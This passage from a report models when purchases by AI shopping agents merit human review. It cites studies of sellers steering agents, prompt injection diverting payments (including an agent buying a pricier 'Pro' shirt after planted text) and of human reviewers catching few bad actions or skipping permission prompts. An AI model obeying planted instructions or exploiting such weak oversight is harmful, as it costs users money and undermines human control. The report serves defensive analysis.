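On the evening of 27 August, Zhang let the nightly changes take effect without approval if they passed automatic checks. Over the next five weeks the agent made 56 changes this way, each within about two minutes of proposing it. The changes added 19 rules, and Zhang later removed 11 of them, after a median of eight days. Zhang may have had reasons to rearrange a strategy other than a bad rule, but the removals suggest that much of the reviewing still happened, about a week late. Because the case involved one operator and no money at risk, it is weak evidence of how fast a staffed review desk would answer, but better evidence that response times in a one-person operation can range from minutes to days.

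A firm with its own records can estimate w without the queue formula. A past request that waited t hours had a 1 − e^(−ht) chance of lapsing, and w is the average of these chances over all the requests in the log. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends tracking how long requests have waited for approval, how many approvals reviewers give per hour and how long they spend on each. Its suggestions for when queues build up include pausing low-priority agents and adding reviewers.

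The firm needs to average the chances that deals lapse, not the waiting times. Suppose that 70% of requests arrive in quiet office hours and wait about two minutes, while 30% arrive at night and wait eight hours. The average wait is 2.4 hours. If h is 1, nearly all the night-time deals lapse and few of the daytime ones do, so w is about 32%. Putting the 2.4-hour average into the queue formula gives 71%, which is far too high and hides the fact that nearly all the losses occur at night. This firm would do better to treat day and night as separate categories, with w about 3% by day and nearly 100% at night, and to stop sending urgent purchases to a reviewer who is off duty.

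### What card checks show

Nobody seems to have published lapse rates for agents' purchases. The closest comparison with plenty of data is card authentication, such as the 3-D Secure challenges that banks send to cardholders. Official sources contain few figures. HM Treasury's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026) reports that the UK's technical standards for strong authentication reduced fraud but caused "burdensome frictions" for customers, but it doesn't count the lost sales. Most available figures come from companies that sell payment services.

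Cardholders completed 79.5% of challenges in February 2026 on the card-authentication network run by Arcot (2026), part of the technology company Broadcom. Timeouts accounted for 55.4% of the failures, so roughly 11% of all challenges ended because nobody finished in time. The *Global Payments Report 2026* by Ravelin (2026), a fraud-prevention firm, gives a worldwide success rate of 76% for January to July 2025, ranging from 36% in Brazil to 95% in the UK. Results were worse when Europe's rules were new, with about 22% of browser transactions and 53% of in-app ones failing to complete the bank's extra step in early 2021, according to card-scheme data cited by EMA (2022), a trade body for electronic-money firms.

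These percentages can't be used directly as w. Some failures are thieves who don't have the cardholder's phone, and the check is meant to stop them. Some shoppers fail once and then pay another way, so the seller still makes the sale. Others give up because the process annoys them. Enterprise Times' *Marqeta* (2026) reports a survey of 1,021 UK adults in which 80% were happy with extra verification. The reasons people gave for abandoning purchases included codes that never arrived or timed out and checkouts that took too much effort. An agent doesn't get annoyed, and it can keep the basket ready, resend the request or look for the same shoes elsewhere.

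An agent's purchase is worse off in one respect, because its user may have given the instruction hours ago and put the phone away. A cardholder who gets a challenge has just pressed "pay" and is looking at the screen. Timeouts are therefore the part of the card data most applicable to agents, although some of these also come from thieves. A firm with no data of its own could try w = 10% and w = 20% and see whether its decision changes. For the trainers and the weaker reviewer, the break-even risk would be 3.8% or 5.0% respectively, so a purchase with a 6% risk should go to review either way, and one with a 4% risk is a close call.

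The differences between countries also suggest that firms can reduce the losses. Visa's *Minimising abandonment in Strong Customer Authentication* attributes abandonment to poorly designed challenges. As a card network, Visa has an interest in that explanation, but French results give it some support. According to Stripe's *The conversion paradox*, French banks challenge cardholders twice as often as banks in other markets and still see high success rates, partly because people there got used to card PINs early. Users of shopping agents may also get better at answering approval requests. If they do, a firm that measures w in the first month will overestimate its later value.

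### Keeping the deal open during review

A reservation stops the clock. If the seller holds the goods and the price for H hours, the deal can lapse only when the reviewer takes longer than that, and the lapse probability becomes

w = e^(−(r − a)H) × h / (h + r − a).

For the busy reviewer with 36 requests an hour and h = 1, a ten-minute hold, like those on many ticket sites, cuts w from 20% to about 10%. A half-hour hold cuts it to 2.7%, which is lower than the quiet reviewer's w without a hold. Some trades offer longer holds. For bookings made at least a week before departure, US rules have long required airlines either to hold a fare for 24 hours or to allow free cancellation within that time. Those 24 hours would have covered Zhang's median wait but not the weekend.

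A hold on the money protects the buyer's cash, but it secures the goods only if the seller has also agreed to keep them. Hotels and car-hire firms routinely have a card issuer set an amount aside and collect it later, and a firm could ask its suppliers to do the same, collecting only after the reviewer approves. Delays imposed by a bank don't reserve the goods either. HM Treasury notes that UK payment firms may delay certain transfers by up to 72 hours when they reasonably suspect that someone has tricked the customer into paying and they need time to contact the customer. Even at a lapse rate of 0.01 per hour, about half of the sound deals delayed for the full 72 hours would be lost.

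Where the buyer has a right to cancel, the agent can buy first and the reviewer can decide afterwards. Consumers in the EU and the UK can cancel most online purchases of goods within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, though the right doesn't cover tickets for events on a set date, made-to-order goods or purchases by businesses. Buying first avoids losing sound deals to waiting, but the buyer has to get the money back if the reviewer rejects the purchase. In the trainers example, with a risk of 5%, the weaker reviewer, 36 requests an hour and fake offers that never lapse, reviewing before payment leaves the buyer about $1.06 worse off per purchase than not reviewing. Ignoring the cost of returns, reviewing afterwards is better than not reviewing if the buyer recovers at least 46% of the money from the manipulated purchases that the reviewer catches. A large shop that sent misleadingly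 described shoes will probably refund them, but a fake shop won't, so purchases from unknown sellers should still wait for review.

The remaining option is to get approval before the deal appears. With the concert tickets, the user can sign an open mandate the night before so that the agent can buy the moment sales begin. Approving a range of prices also avoids a second review when the price moves slightly. The trading agent similarly noted that it should treat its trigger prices as zones of about 1% either way. For larger moves, the reviewer needs current figures, which AllPath's approval screen recalculates each time someone opens it. One sample card shows an order triggered at $154.62 with the share now at $164.15, or 6.2% higher.

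The user signs an advance approval before seeing the offer, so this method works best when software can check every condition that matters, such as the exact model of shoe, the seller and the price. It gives little protection when a condition is vague, such as "near the main stage".

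## Estimating how often agents are manipulated and what it costs

Manipulation can cost an agent's user money in two ways. In a diverted payment, the agent pays a fake shop or the wrong account, and the user loses the whole sum. In a steered choice, the agent buys a real product from a real seller but pays too much or passes over a better one. For the $200 trainers, L is $200 if the payment is diverted but may be only $26 if the agent is steered. Steering also seems much more common, so a firm should estimate p and L separately for each.

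### How easily sellers steer agents

In 2025, one extra sentence on a product page changed what many agents bought. In more than 80,000 trials, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, gave 17 models pairs of similar products and added a line to one of them, for example that it was a best seller. Averaged over ten such lines, the addition changed the product's chance of being chosen by 37 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4, 31 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 13 for GPT-5. When both products had the same price and rating, the effect was more than 50 points for all three. Some of these changes were sensible, because a few of the lines offered real benefits such as free shipping.

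Thirty people chose between the same pairs before the researchers matched prices and ratings, and their choices shifted by 9.9 points. Eight of the 17 models shifted more than that and nine shifted less, so an agent is not necessarily easier to sway than its user.

Labels and position also affect what agents buy. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock shop called ACES that shows eight products in two rows, and randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels. An "Overall Pick" label raised a product's chance of being chosen from 10% to 24% with Claude Sonnet 4, to 20% with GPT-4.1 and to 43% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. All three models chose products in the top row more often, and telling them to ignore position made little difference.

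*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft simulation in which buyers' agents negotiated with the agents of restaurants and contractors. Some sellers used fake awards, invented reviews or scare stories about rivals. These tricks had little effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Flash, but GPT-4o and two small open models paid the dishonest sellers more often. Every model favoured the offer that arrived first, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time, so a seller with a poor offer may be able to win a sale just by replying quickly. Even Claude Sonnet 4.5, which resisted all the tricks, took the first offer every time in some tests.

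These models are all old by late 2026, but newer ones can still be steered. In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) built nine mock marketplaces, each in two versions with the same products and facts. One version was neutral. The other used eight common selling methods, including sponsored placement, urgency messages and fees that appear late, but gave no false information. Agents from five model families bought the best product in 78.6% of runs in the neutral version and 17.3% of runs in the other. The strongest agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 91.0% to 53.8%.

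Those results were for GPT-5.6 Sol at a low reasoning setting. In the general-retail shop, a high setting raised its score under steering from 52% to 90%. But in a catalogue of 2,112 products, its score fell from 90% without steering to zero in 50 attempts with it, even at the high setting. The agent never looked past the first of 88 pages of results.

To get p from figures like these, a firm should subtract the mistakes the agent makes anyway. GPT-5.6 Sol missed the best product 9% of the time without steering and 46% of the time with it, so steering accounts for about 37 points. That still overstates p for most real shops, because the test used all eight methods at once and counted any purchase except the single best product as a failure, however small the difference. Li and colleagues call it a stress test, not an estimate of how often agents fail on real platforms. But sponsored placement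 alone, which is common, cut GPT-5.6 Sol's score in the general-retail shop from 100% to 63%.

Much of this is ordinary selling, but the buyer loses the same amount whether or not the seller lied. A firm deciding which purchases to review can therefore reasonably count both kinds of loss.

### What a steered choice costs

One way to estimate L is to measure how much extra an agent will pay because of a seller's claim. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, offered models two equivalent products, added a sentence to one and raised its price until the model chose it half the time. With GPT-4o, a claim that over 10,000 customers had chosen a pair of headphones offset a 12.9% price increase, or about $17 on a $130 pair. A recommendation from "audio experts" offset a 19.8% increase, and "only a few left in stock" offset 1.6%.

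For most of the models and sentences, the extra a model would pay was between zero and about 22%. A Claude Sonnet model would pay only 1.8% more when shown the sentence about 10,000 customers, while Amazon's Nova Micro kept choosing the more expensive headphones at over twice the price because price had little effect on its choices. Since the results vary so much and most of these models are old, a firm should treat 13%, or $26 on the trainers, as a placeholder until it has tested its own agent.

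The answer also depends on what else is for sale. Allouah and colleagues estimated that moving a product from the bottom row to the top offset roughly a doubling of its price for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, and a 17% increase for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Buecheler and colleagues found that being listed first offset a price increase of at most 3.2% for models that take price into account. One likely reason for the gap is that an overcharge is obvious when two products are otherwise the same, but hard to spot among eight different ones. The doubling is also an extrapolation, because the experiment varied prices much less than that. L is therefore probably small for printer paper and larger for goods that are hard to compare.

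Text planted across several pages can cost the user more. In an example from *AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a user wanted a T-shirt for less than $70, and the agent had instructions to keep costs down. In a shop without planted text, the agent paid $13.71. When the researchers added text promoting premium products to the search results and descriptions, it bought a "Pro" version for $49.99, 3.6 times as much. The user lost up to $36.28, or 73% of the price paid, and the $70 limit did not prevent this. The researchers chose this single case as an illustration. Across all their tests of this kind of attack, the success rate ranged from 5.3% against Claude 4.5 Sonnet to 92.2% against Qwen-3, with 73.7% against GPT-5.1.

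A seller can also charge more to a buyer who seems able to afford it. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) had an agent shop for headphones on behalf of fictional customers willing to pay between $50 and $500. The agent knew only a description of the customer, such as a consultant who travels a lot. Another model then read the agent's conversation with the seller and estimated the customer's limit. Its estimates rose almost dollar for dollar with the true limit, although they were off by $48 on average. When the agent had a secret dollar budget instead of a description, the estimates rose by only 21 cents per dollar. The experiment didn't test whether sellers would use the information, but a seller who did could take most of the $20 gain on the trainers. Users can limit this risk by giving the agent a budget and saying little about themselves.

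The next table gives the break-even level for each kind of loss, assuming a $200 purchase and the reviewers described earlier. Losses are measured against the next-best offer.

| What goes wrong | L | Review starts at (weaker reviewer) | Review starts at (better reviewer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent pays a fake shop | $200 | 3.1% | 2.7% |
| The agent overpays as badly as for the T-shirt | $145 | 4.3% | 3.6% |
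| The agent overpays by 13% of $200 | $26 | 20.5% | 17.7% |

The figure in the last row is probably too low, because a reviewer who sees the right shoes from a real shop may not notice that they cost $26 too much. If the weaker reviewer caught only one in five such purchases, review would save more than it costs only when the risk was above about 35%.

Software is a better defence than human review against small overpayments because it can compare offers more easily. Li and colleagues gave agents a tool that records the user's requirements before the search and can check, before payment, whether the agent has looked widely enough. In the large catalogue, GPT-5.6 Sol then found the best product 80% of the time, up from zero. With similar advice given as a written instruction, it did so only 13% of the time. In the general-retail shop, GPT-5.6 Terra, a smaller model, took 2.6 times as long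 with the tool, which matters if the deal might disappear.

### How often planted instructions work

Prompt injection, which is text planted to override the user's instructions, can cause an agent to pay a criminal. In the 2025 Magentic Marketplace tests, it often redirected every payment by GPT-4o and two small open models but had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The best recent figures come from a July 2026 test by the company Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each against each model. Successful attacks would have led to harm such as fraud or stolen data or passwords. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), none succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, in which a separate program checks the agent's actions. Attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 5.83% of the time with its own automatic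 review switched on, and 19.03% of the time with full access.

Anthropic commissioned the test, and its models did best. The agents were coding tools connected to a browser, not shopping agents, and OpenAI has since updated its automatic review. Trajectory Labs had developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. A criminal who tuned an attack to a particular shopping agent's model would probably succeed more often.

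### From a success rate to p

Every run in the Trajectory Labs test contained an attack, but most real purchases don't. To get p, a firm has to multiply the success rate by the exposure, which is the chance that the agent meets an attack at all. If a share d of listings is hostile and the agent reads n of them, then

p = (1 − (1 − d)^n) × s,

where s is the success rate. Suppose that 1 listing in 200 is hostile and the agent reads 10. The exposure is 1 − 0.995^10, or 4.9%. With GPT-5.6 Sol's two success rates, p is 0.29% with automatic review and 0.93% with full access.

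| Hostile listings | Listings read | Exposure | p if 5.83% of attacks succeed | p if 19.03% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2,000 | 10 | 0.5% | 0.03% | 0.09% |
| 1 in 200 | 10 | 4.9% | 0.29% | 0.93% |
| 1 in 200 | 100 | 39.4% | 2.3% | 7.5% |
| 1 in 20 | 10 | 40.1% | 2.3% | 7.6% |

The formula includes only one chance of manipulation per purchase, no matter how many hostile listings the agent reads. If each hostile listing had an independent chance of manipulating the agent, the figures in the last two rows would rise to about 2.9% and 9.1%.

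In the first two rows, p is well below the 3.1% at which it becomes worth asking the weaker reviewer about the trainers. For the company that gains only 2% by choosing one paper supplier over another, a risk of 0.93% would justify reviewing orders above about $265, but a risk of 0.29% would not justify reviewing orders of any size.

The third row shows a drawback of searching more widely. An agent that reads 100 listings is more likely to find the best product, but it is also eight times as likely to encounter a hostile listing as one that reads 10. A firm can avoid much of this risk by limiting wide searches to sellers it already trusts.

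Fake shops may be a bigger danger than planted instructions. CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* (2026) reports that AI tools have been accidentally steering shoppers to scammers' sites. A convincing page and a low price may be enough to fool an agent that is still obeying its user, so the Trajectory Labs success rates are weak evidence about this risk. If 1 listing in 200 leads to a fake shop and the agent picks at random from 10 listings, it will pay a fake shop 0.5% of the time. If the low price makes the agent choose the fake shop half the time it sees one, p is 2.4%, close to the break-even level.

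Diversion and steering can also justify review together when neither would alone. Suppose buying the trainers carries a 0.93% risk of diversion and a 15% risk of being steered into a $26 overpayment, and the weaker reviewer catches both equally well. Review then prevents an average of $2.75 in losses per purchase and costs $2.67 in lost deals and the reviewer's time. If only one of the risks were present, review would cost more than it saved.

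A firm can estimate most of these quantities from its agent's history. It can estimate d by checking a random sample of the listings the agent has read. To measure steering, the firm can have the agent repeat 100 past purchases with the results shuffled and the promotional text removed. If the agent finds a better deal in 12 of them, steering affected up to 12% of purchases, and the average difference in price gives a rough L. Agents don't always make the same choice twice, so the firm should also repeat the purchases with the pages unchanged and subtract any improvements found in that run.

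### When a firm has seen no losses

Public reports are of limited help in estimating p. *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams* (Revell, 2026) reports that a group of banks is concerned that shopping agents could expose card details and weaken payment security. This warning doesn't give a rate, which would require counting all purchases by agents as well as the manipulated ones. Many losses could also go unnoticed. If the $20 million in agents' orders that Stripe recorded over the Black Friday weekend came from purchases of $100 each, agents made 200,000 purchases. At a risk of 0.29%, about 580 of these would have been manipulated, spread across many users and shops.

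A firm with no manipulated purchases in its records can still put an upper limit on p, the probability that a purchase is manipulated. If none of n independent purchases was manipulated, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that p is below about 3/n. The chance of n purchases all being free of manipulation is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n.

The rule assumes that reviewers catch every manipulated purchase they check. If they catch only a share q of them, the limit is 3/(nq). A firm whose weaker reviewer has checked 1,000 purchases and found nothing can conclude that p is below about 0.67%, not 0.3%. It would need about 215 clean checks to show that p is below the 3.1% break-even level. Purchases that nobody checked don't count toward n, even if nobody complained about them.

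For the three Claude models, the rule gives a success rate below 3/720, or 0.42%. But the ten runs of a scenario are likely to succeed or fail together. If they always do, the test contains only 72 independent results, and the limit rises to 4.2%. With an exposure of 4.9%, p is below 0.02% under the first limit and below 0.20% under the second, so planted instructions wouldn't be a reason to review the trainers in either case.

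Manipulated purchases can be linked because many agents run on the same few models, and a trick that fools one copy of a model will probably fool the others. Suppose a firm's agent buys 1,000 items a month at $200 each, and the average probability that a purchase is manipulated, p, is 0.29%. If the manipulated purchases are independent, the firm loses about $580 in a typical month and almost never more than $2,000. Suppose instead that each month has a 2.9% chance that someone finds a trick that works on 10% of the purchases. The average loss is still $580 a month, but the firm loses $20,000 in a month when someone finds a trick and nothing in the others.

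That firm has about an even chance of going two years without a loss. If it then applied the rule of three to its 24,000 purchases, it would conclude that p was below 0.0125%, but the true average is 23 times that limit. It should apply the rule to the 24 months instead, which would show only that less than about 12.5% of months are bad. Switching models doesn't remove every shared risk, because Louck (2026), in *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms*, found flaws in three agent payment systems, including AP2, that can be exploited whichever model the agent runs.

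A firm should also start counting again when its agent's model changes. In the ACES experiments, Gemini 2.5 Flash went from favoring the bottom row of the page to favoring the top after an update, although the shop and the products were the same. A year of clean purchases with the old version would have revealed little about which sellers could steer the new one.

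## Measuring what a human reviewer catches

The break-even rule needs a catch rate (q) and a wrongful refusal rate (f) for the people who review an agent's purchases. Few firms have measured either. The next table shows how assuming that reviewers always decide correctly affects the trainers example, in which 5% of deals lapse during review and each review costs 50 cents.

| Reviewer | q | f | Review is the best choice when the risk is between |
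|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 0.7% and 97.4% |
| Better reviewer | 75.8% | 14.2% | 2.7% and 25.4% |
| Weaker reviewer | 45% | 8.3% | 3.1% and 13.9% |
| Inattentive reviewer | 13.6% | 3% | 5.5% and 9.8% |
| Exhausted reviewer | 5% | 3% | Never |

Suppose a firm assumes its reviewer is perfect but has the inattentive one. At a 2% risk, it expects review to add $2.52 per purchase compared with paying at once, but review actually loses $1.32. The mistake costs far more at high risk. At a 50% risk, the firm should refuse the purchase, but it expects to gain $9 on average by asking its reviewer. The inattentive reviewer approves most of the manipulated purchases, so the firm loses about $73 on average.

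### How often people stop a dangerous command

The catch rate for an inattentive reviewer comes from a study Anthropic published in August 2026, when it made automatic checking the default in its coding tool. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to work with a coding agent in a test environment. They knew the vendor was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. A classifier, here a program that blocks actions it judges dangerous, stopped 937 of the same commands (89%).

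The testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

The testers also added little to the classifier. It missed 116 dangerous commands, and they stopped only six of those, about 5%. A firm whose software already blocks suspicious purchases should therefore measure q on the manipulated purchases that get past the software. Its reviewers may do much worse on these than on manipulated purchases in general.

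The experiment gives no f for the testers or the classifier. The 3% in the table is a guess based on ordinary use of the coding tool, where users approve 97% of single permission prompts. Since most of those prompts are probably safe, f can't be much higher than 3%. The missing f matters more for the classifier, because a program that stopped 89% of dangerous commands could also block half of all safe ones.

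Users of the same tool reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes before starting work, which suggests that they read plans more carefully than single commands. The figure doesn't measure the share of bad plans they catch, because people also reject a plan when they prefer another approach. A shopping agent could similarly show the user three offers to choose from, or a week's shopping list, rather than a series of payments to approve.

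### What carries over from commands to purchases

The testers had none of their own money or code at stake, so a shopper spending $200 would probably pay more attention. A shopper also needs no technical knowledge to see that the shoes are the wrong size. But the testers could see the dangerous command in the prompt, while a false description of concert seats looks the same on the screen as a true one. So 13.6% is a poor estimate of q for purchases, but the decline with repetition seems likely to apply to them too.

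Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, provides closer evidence. In one part of the experiment, 34 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day, approving or refusing each of its 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for. On average, participants blocked 59.6% of these and approved 94.1% of the necessary ones, which gives a q of about 60% and an f of about 6%. Two of the seven were purchases. About 35% of participants approved $12 travel insurance, and 32% approved a $25 airport lounge pass.

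Another group first wrote standing rules for each kind of action, and most chose to have the assistant ask them about spending. When it asked, 61% approved the insurance and 61% the lounge pass. The groups weren't fully comparable, because Yan recruited some of the second group later. Even so, the gap is a reason to measure q again whenever a firm changes its permission system.

A reviewer can see an unrequested lounge pass on the approval screen. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested a manipulation that was harder to spot, in which a compromised travel agent inflated the price of a rival company's ticket to make its preferred one look better. Only 7.9% of participants noticed anything odd after seeing a general warning at the start, and 15% did when an alert interrupted them. In a web-search task, where checking was easier, the same kind of alert raised the figure from 9.8%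 to 50%. These figures aren't values of q, because someone who notices a problem may still approve the purchase. But alerts seem to work much better when the reviewer can check the problem quickly, for example by seeing an independently obtained price next to the agent's.

Reviewers also catch some kinds of tricks more often than others. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had a small group of people supervise agents on web pages with manipulative designs. The supervisors avoided every trick that relied on false urgency but only a third of those that relied on hidden information. When the agent asked for confirmation before placing an order, they almost always checked its work, but they tended to look only at the product it had chosen. One said, "I did not even see other ones." This makes it hard to catch cases where a page has steered the agent's choice,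 so a firm needs a separate q for them.

Asking reviewers how careful they are can't replace testing them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a survey of software practitioners, found that 47.7% believed they read permission requests carefully. In the travel agent experiment, 75.9% of participants said beforehand they often checked AI output, but only 8.6% noticed anything wrong across all the tasks when they had only the general warning.

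### How the approval screen changes q and f

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 80 unpaid volunteers each saw one of four screens. Together they made 960 decisions about an agent's requests involving email and calendars, cloud documents and procurement. The weaker and better reviewers are groups of volunteers who saw different screens.

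| What the screen shows | q | f | Median time | Review is the best choice between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 seconds | 3.1% and 13.9% |
| The exact details as well | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23.4 seconds | 2.8% and 16.7% |
| Also the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 67.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 seconds | 2.7% and 20.6% |
| The same facts, with a summary of the consequences | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33.2 seconds | 2.7% and 25.4% |

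The summary screen shows how the pending action relates to what came before. In one example, a user lets an agent send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file with a harmless name. The summary shows that the agent built the file from the raw invoice rows, which the user had told it not to send.

Approvals of unsafe requests fell from 55.0% with the first screen to 24.2% with the last, and approvals of sound requests fell from 91.7% to 85.8%. At $30 an hour, the extra 17 seconds cost about 14 cents. For the trainers at a 5% risk, the better reviewer's decisions are worth $1.86 more than the weaker one's before subtracting that cost, so the summary screen is well worth the money. At a 1% risk, the screen isn't worth its cost because the better reviewer does slightly worse than the weaker one.

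The evidence that the summary itself helps is weak. It adds no facts to the log. The adjusted rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with the summary screen than with the log screen, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. When a violation depended on several steps in sequence, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each screen. Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers the facts, so a firm with a limited budget should start by showing the user's original instructions, the seller and the exact item.

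Some of the improvement may also come from reviewers being stricter rather than better informed. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* describes signal detection theory in the context of airport screening. The theory treats how well a person can tell good cases from bad ones separately from how readily they say no. Under the theory's standard model, people with the short description would have caught about 57% of the unsafe requests if they had been as ready to refuse as people with the summary. Greater strictness therefore accounts for about 12 of the 31 points between the two catch rates, and better judgement for the other 19.

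Reviewers' readiness to refuse also depends on how common bad cases are, and half of the requests in the experiment were malicious. The review *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people who search X-ray images catch fewer targets and raise fewer false alarms when targets appear in 2% of images than in 50%. If rarity made the weaker reviewer less suspicious and f fell to 3%, the standard model predicts that q would fall to about 27%. Review of the trainers would then be worthwhile between 3.3% and 11.4%. Fatigue could reduce q further, so a firm should treat the figures from this experiment as optimistic.

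The summaries in the experiment were always correct, but the software that has to detect violations in practice found 107 of 120 when Hossain and colleagues tested it. If reviewers do as badly as those with the short description whenever the software misses a violation, the better reviewer's q falls from 75.8% to about 72%. The software may miss more violations in purchases, because it can't detect from a record of the agent's actions that a seller has lied about the seats. For that, it needs an outside source, such as the venue's seating plan.

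### Why reviewers check less over time

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to open-source projects. From the first half of each person's reviews to the second, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share of reviews requesting changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Most of the other reviews contained only comments. The reviewers may have got used to approving, or the agents may have improved, since their developers updated them during the study.

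Some of the evidence favours habit as the explanation. Approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, and the agents' submissions didn't get smaller. Reviewers also left fewer comments on specific lines, down from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. Yu and colleagues interpret this as a loss of effort, but better code would also give reviewers less to comment on. The study didn't measure code quality directly, so it can't show which explanation is right.

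A firm that looks only at its approval rate has the same problem. Suppose that reviewers never refuse a sound purchase, that 20% of purchases are manipulated, and that reviewers catch 56% of those (q = 56%). They then refuse 11.2% of all purchases and approve 88.8%. The approval rate would rise to 94.4% if manipulated purchases became half as common, but also if reviewers became half as likely to catch them.

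Reviewers may also check less because they gain too little from careful checking to justify the effort. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task personally, hand it to an AI system and check the result, or hand it over without checking. The worker chooses the option that is best for them, given what they gain from success, what they lose from failure and the effort involved. The employer has more at stake but doesn't control how hard the worker checks.

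A simplified version for purchases leaves out lapses and wrongful refusals. Let ℓ be the part of the loss that falls on the reviewer, and suppose that s minutes of checking catch a share 1 − e^(−s) of manipulated purchases, at a cost to the reviewer of 50 cents a minute. The reviewer's net benefit from checking is

pℓ(1 − e^(−s)) − 0.5s.

The first minute catches 63% of manipulated purchases and each further minute catches less, so the reviewer stops when another moment of checking costs more than it saves them. At that point,

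q = 1 − 0.5/(pℓ),

or zero if pℓ is 50 cents or less. At a risk of 5%, a shopper who would lose the full $200 checks for three minutes and catches 95% of manipulated purchases. An employee who would suffer only the equivalent of $20, perhaps through an awkward talk with a manager, checks for 42 seconds and catches 50%. If the employee's share is $10, they don't check at all.

In this example, making the agent safer may not reduce the firm's losses. The share of all purchases that are manipulated and get past the reviewer is p(1 − q), which equals 0.5/ℓ as long as the reviewer does some checking. For the employee with $20 at stake, that share is 2.5% whether the risk is 10% or 5%, because the employee checks less as the agent improves. Whether the reduced checking exactly offsets the lower risk depends on the assumed curve, but Huang and colleagues similarly find that a more capable AI system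 can lead workers who are poor at checking to rely on it too much, which lowers the quality of their work.

The change can also be sudden. In their model, the worker's payoff rises or falls in a straight line with the share of tasks they hand over, so they hand over either everything or nothing. A small improvement in the agent could therefore lead an office buyer to stop comparing suppliers and approve the agent's choices without reading them. The shift is gradual if each additional task handed over brings greater drawbacks than the one before, so buyers in real offices may change more slowly. Even so, a firm shouldn't assume that a buyer who checked purchases carefully last year still does.

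One remedy in the model is for the employer to reward checks it can observe. A firm could record whether reviewers open the seller's page, but a reviewer can open a page without reading it. Rewarding reviewers for catching test cases is harder to game.

### Testing reviewers with planted purchases

Airports insert stored X-ray images of weapons into the images of real bags and record how many the screeners catch. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar test for people who oversee AI agents at the companies that develop them. It notes that US clinical laboratories must also process samples whose known results are withheld from staff. A company can test its purchase reviewers the same way, by mixing purchases that should be rejected in with real ones and recording how many the reviewers catch.

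A firm can copy real orders from its records and change one thing in each, such as replacing the seller with a fake shop, raising the price by 13% or adding a false claim about the product. It then disables payment on the altered orders and sends them to reviewers among the ordinary requests. The share of altered orders that reviewers refuse is q. The firm should calculate q separately for fake shops and steered choices, and for the start and end of a shift.

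The firm can estimate f without planting anything. If reviewers refuse a share R of all real purchases, then

f = (R − pq) / (1 − p).

With a refusal rate of 3%, a risk p of 1% and a q of 45%, f is about 2.6%. A second person should also recheck some of the refused orders. If nearly all of them were manipulated, p is probably higher than the firm thought and f lower.

A few test cases give only a rough estimate of q. If reviewers catch 9 of 20, the estimate is 45%, but the 95% interval runs from 23% to 68%. With f at 8.3%, the break-even risk for the trainers could be anywhere from 2.2% to 5.5%. Catching 45 of 100 narrows that range to between 2.6% and 3.9%. If 2% of requests are tests, 100 tests take 5,000 requests, or about ten working days for five reviewers who each handle 100 a day. More frequent tests would take fewer days, but they would also make manipulated purchases seem more common,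 which would keep reviewers unusually alert. Airports want that effect, so they run their tests permanently. A firm that tests for two weeks and then stops should expect q to fall afterwards.

Test cases also have to look real. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, studied an airport where screeners caught 88% of the inserted images. Other screeners at the same airport judged that 34% of the images contained visible flaws or implausible scenes, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. In the worst case, screeners caught all of the unrealistic images because they looked fake, and only about 82% of the realistic ones. For purchases, a made-up seller with no reviews or a price that ends oddly could reveal the test. Even realistic tests cover only the tricks the firm has thought of.

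The tests should run through the live approval system, because reviewers may have switched off the prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examined 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files and identified user review as a contributing factor in 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions with its coding tool started with permission checks bypassed. If a manager with a q of 45% approves 30% of requests automatically, the firm's catch rate is about 32%, but a test that makes the manager look at every request would measure 45%.

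## Setting the threshold when reviewers are scarce

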